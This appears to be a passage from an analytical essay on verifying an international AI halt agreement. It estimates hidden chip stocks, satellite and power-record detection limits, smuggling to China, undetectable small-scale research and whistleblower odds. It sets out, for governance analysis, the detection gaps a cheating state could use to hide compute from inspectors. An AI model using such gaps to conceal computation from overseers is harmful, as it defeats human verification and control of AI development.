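The threat of force is a weak part of the MIRI argument. The bombing of Iran in 2025 left inspectors with less access. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could threaten the other's data centres as safely as the coalition threatened Iraq. Fear could also make leaders quicker to treat a refused visit or a missing record as proof of a secret project, even if that project had ended. Many governments made that mistake about Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

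## How much secret AI work could go undetected

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's case for its agreement rests on inspection as well as fear. Its post answering the cheating objection considers secret training runs and secret research separately. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity, while research into better methods may need very little of any of these. The team is optimistic about finding the chips but more tentative about finding the research, where it says its ideas "are still in development".

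### Counting the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. According to the MIRI team, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print those processors. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories and compare the number of parts at each stage of production. The team expects this to account for effectively all new chips, though it notes that China is developing its own supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists computing power among the most promising things to check, since developers cannot do without it.

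Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and several sites can increasingly share one training run, so finding the largest buildings would not be enough. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared sites and counting the chips. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering.

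Companies have already sold millions of chips, and these are harder to account for. The MIRI post says "nobody knows" how many would escape a count and gives a guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, with no calculation behind it. The number should fall over time as chips wear out, but the team knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use chip ownership records to examine how much secret AI work could go undetected. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, and their data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller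 companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips anyone has hidden. Ownership records also do not show where chips are, and Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only 15 per cent of the total.

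A third estimate accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. By this estimate, if China prepared competently for a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. These figures come from a reader's comment quoting them under the group's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*.

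That is three times MIRI's highest guess, but the world stock in the scenario is much larger. For 1.5 million to be less than 1.4 per cent of the total, the total must exceed 107 million chips, about five times the present 20.2 million. The same percentages of the present stock give roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips, which is within MIRI's range. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rest on judgment and, according to the AI Futures post, members of its own team had different intuitions about covert projects.

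### Finding the buildings

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above that size by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers that normally stand beside much larger buildings. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip site has no distinctive features on the outside.

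The main evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test measured how often the program recognises a data centre, but not how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag across a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis.

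People who search for data centres put the limit higher. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that even these may be impossible to pick out without knowing roughly where to look. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI says its searches may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have significant computing power. Both groups use commercial images and public documents. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, though they failed to recognise Iraq's plant at Tarmiya.

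Satellites are better at following a site that somebody already suspects. The Federation of American Scientists describes a dispute over xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image that October showed 12. According to the same report, a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening, which would give a suspicious government several chances to photograph the construction.

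Electricity records could also help, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady loads, so the records alone would not identify AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which would be feasible to check. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100-equivalents need. Investigators would also need the power companies' cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

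All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide them, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They say the range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself,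 but a cheater could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them. For the next few years, then, an agreement would depend mainly on the three that rely on people, which are the kinds of sources that exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Harack and colleagues also think that workable methods exist for some AI rules, but they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

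### What a hidden stock could train

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all the chips in a hidden stock worked together on one training run at a third of that speed, they would reach three of the proposed limits in the following times. The lowest limit is the ceiling in MIRI's agreement, the middle one comes from another proposal, and the highest is in two others.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
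|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3½ days | 5 weeks | 9½ years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3½ days | 11 months |
| 500,000 | 2 hours | 17 hours | 10 weeks |

Even the smallest stock in MIRI's range could therefore break MIRI's own limit within a week. Breaking the limit would not by itself be dangerous, because published models such as DeepSeek-R1 are already several times above it. In a hundred days, 10,000 chips could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's about seven times. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, according to the CSIS think-tank paper *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and those chips were slower than H100s.

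The top of MIRI's range, 500,000 H100-equivalents, would draw about 500 megawatts. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 drew about 300, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). MIRI's guess counts chips wherever they are, so the missing chips could be spread across many sites. If a cheater could make them work together, it would have more computing power than any developer had in one place in early 2025. Nobody knows whether that is enough to build a superintelligence, so the width of MIRI's range matters more than its midpoint.

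The danger from a secret project also depends on how fast lawful projects advance. An AI Futures author, replying to comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, notes that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not. The scenario therefore lets lawful projects keep adding chips, so that a secret project with about 1 per cent of the world's computing power falls behind. Under MIRI's halt, no lawful project would be pulling ahead of the secret one.

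### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions. This smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips escape a control that a government is trying to enforce.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up public allegations (nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents), discounts them for false reports and shipments that may not have arrived, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each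 probably sold, which gives about 700,000.

The scaling depends on Epoch AI's guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based the central value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates are close, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the match is not independent confirmation.

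Official cases are better evidence that large-scale smuggling happens than of its total size. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. They say $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. No court has tested these charges yet. According to a plea deal in a smaller case, 1,776 H100s reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Together, these documented purchases and shipments are tiny compared with the estimates.

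Epoch AI's median is higher than the top of MIRI's range, but the smugglers were not evading the kind of system that MIRI proposes. Buyers in many countries could lawfully own the chips, and no international inspectors counted the chips after delivery. China had not agreed to the restrictions, and selling the chips inside China is legal, so its authorities had no duty to stop the trade. Under an agreement, China would have promised to declare its chips and admit inspectors.

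Smuggling on the open market is also easier to measure than a secret government project would be. Smugglers need customers, so American newspapers found dozens of sellers and interviewed some about the size of their orders, whereas a ministry collecting chips for its own laboratory would not advertise. Smuggled chips have also gone to many different buyers, so 660,000 chips in China does not mean that any one project could use them all. The smuggling evidence therefore probably overstates how many chips a determined state could gather under inspection and understates how well it could keep the secret.

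Past smuggling would still complicate any new count, because sales records may list a company in one country as the owner of chips that are now in another. If Epoch AI is right, inspectors who relied on those records could start with an error of several hundred thousand chips, unless the governments involved corrected it.

### Research on a few chips

Research would be much harder for inspectors to find. In a 2025 paper, Peter Barnett studied the new algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), he found that developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That corresponds to about 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s could finish in under a week at the rate assumed above.

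The MIRI team's post, apparently citing the same study, reports that about two-thirds of the innovations used less than 16 H100s. MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so on these figures, those innovations could have come from equipment that inspectors would have had no reason to visit. The team concludes that even thorough controls on chips would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation, so it proposes limits on research as well.

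Scher, who works on MIRI's technical governance team, considers clusters of eight chips "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. He also concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Iraq needed magnets that filled a convoy of trucks, and the Soviet germ programme needed fermentation plants and test chambers, whereas an improved algorithm can be a few pages of code.

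However, Scher reports that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and cites a 2025 study that found that several of the most important innovations depend on scale. A cheater would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to find. If it used a declared data centre, it would be subject to another of MIRI's proposals, a list of approved training methods. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations and hand over the code, which inspectors would check, probably with software, for methods not on the list.

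The list would not work on chips that inspectors don't know about. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about 50 minutes, so even the bottom of MIRI's range would be enough for many such tests. A large enough hidden stock would undermine the limits on research as well as the limit on training. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. People still disagree about how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research, so nobody can say what size of hidden stock would be harmless.

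### Insiders when AI does the research

The MIRI team finds it somewhat reassuring that few people can do this research. It puts the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical. The post's author guesses that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate without the top 500 researchers. Governments could then focus on checking whether 500 known people were still doing what they claimed. The author calls these numbers "uncertain gut estimates".

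Scher lists 28 ways of checking limits on research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for exposing secret projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to their families, which would have mattered to a Soviet scientist. Some of his other methods depend on cooperation that governments may not give. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections with no right of refusal, but no state has ever asked for one.

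The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues observe. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing it, whatever the others do. The chance that somebody will reveal it within a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of people:

| People who know | Chance of exposure within a year |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
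| 30 | 26% |
| 5 | 5% |

One per cent is only an illustration, and it is far too high for the Soviet Union. Hundreds of people probably knew Biopreparat's purpose, yet it went for years without a defection that convinced Western leaders. But even at a lower rate, the number of people who know a secret would still matter, and AI may reduce that number.

According to the MIRI post of November 2025, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI research, and checking would become harder if that changed. By the summer of 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. He argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI can do it. Experts who might have defected would then have little involvement in a secret project.

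Some people would still know about a secret AI project, because officials would have to approve it and somebody would have to read the results. Engineers would have to maintain the machines, but they need not know what the chips are computing, just as most staff at the Soviet virus institute Vector lacked clearance for its weapons work. An engineer who suspected something could tell an inspector where to look but not what the project had achieved.

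Automating research would help inspectors in one respect because, as Scher notes, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists. Inspectors could screen what users ask AI systems to do on declared chips and flag forbidden research. But running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so this would give high confidence only if inspectors were monitoring nearly all chips.

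Both groups conclude that an agreement would work better if it came early. *Additional research for Plan A* describes covert projects as "much more worrying" if a deal begins when AI is already rapidly improving itself. By then, a cheater would start with hidden chips and capable AI researchers to run on them.

### Months against years

Other governments took between just under three years and about 45 years to prove the four historical violations, but many of the times in the table of training runs are days or weeks. In the inspection model described earlier, inspectors with a 10 per cent yearly chance of discovering a project would catch only about 3 per cent of projects that last a hundred days. To catch a quarter of them, they would need a yearly chance of about 65 per cent.

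This comparison is too pessimistic about catching the whole project, because a training run is only its last stage. The cheater must first gather the chips and find or build somewhere to run them, and inspectors could notice each step. In the AI Futures estimate, China spends a year preparing before the deal begins. The Supermicro case also suggests that investigators can sometimes work faster than they did against the Soviet Union. The servers that prosecutors describe most specifically arrived in the spring of 2025, and the indictment was public within about a year. But that is only one case, and it concerns smugglers whom investigators caught.

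Whether inspectors catch a cheater in time also depends on where governments set the limit. A cheater with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine and a half years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Iraq's enrichment work stayed secret for about that long, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the cheater first. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take the same cheater half a week. A higher limit is easier to enforce, but it permits more powerful models.

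Secret projects may not stay easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs, so governments would have to lower the limit over time and search for ever smaller sites. Secret research could also reduce the computation needed. If it cut that amount to a tenth, the project that would have taken 10,000 chips nine and a half years would take them less than one.
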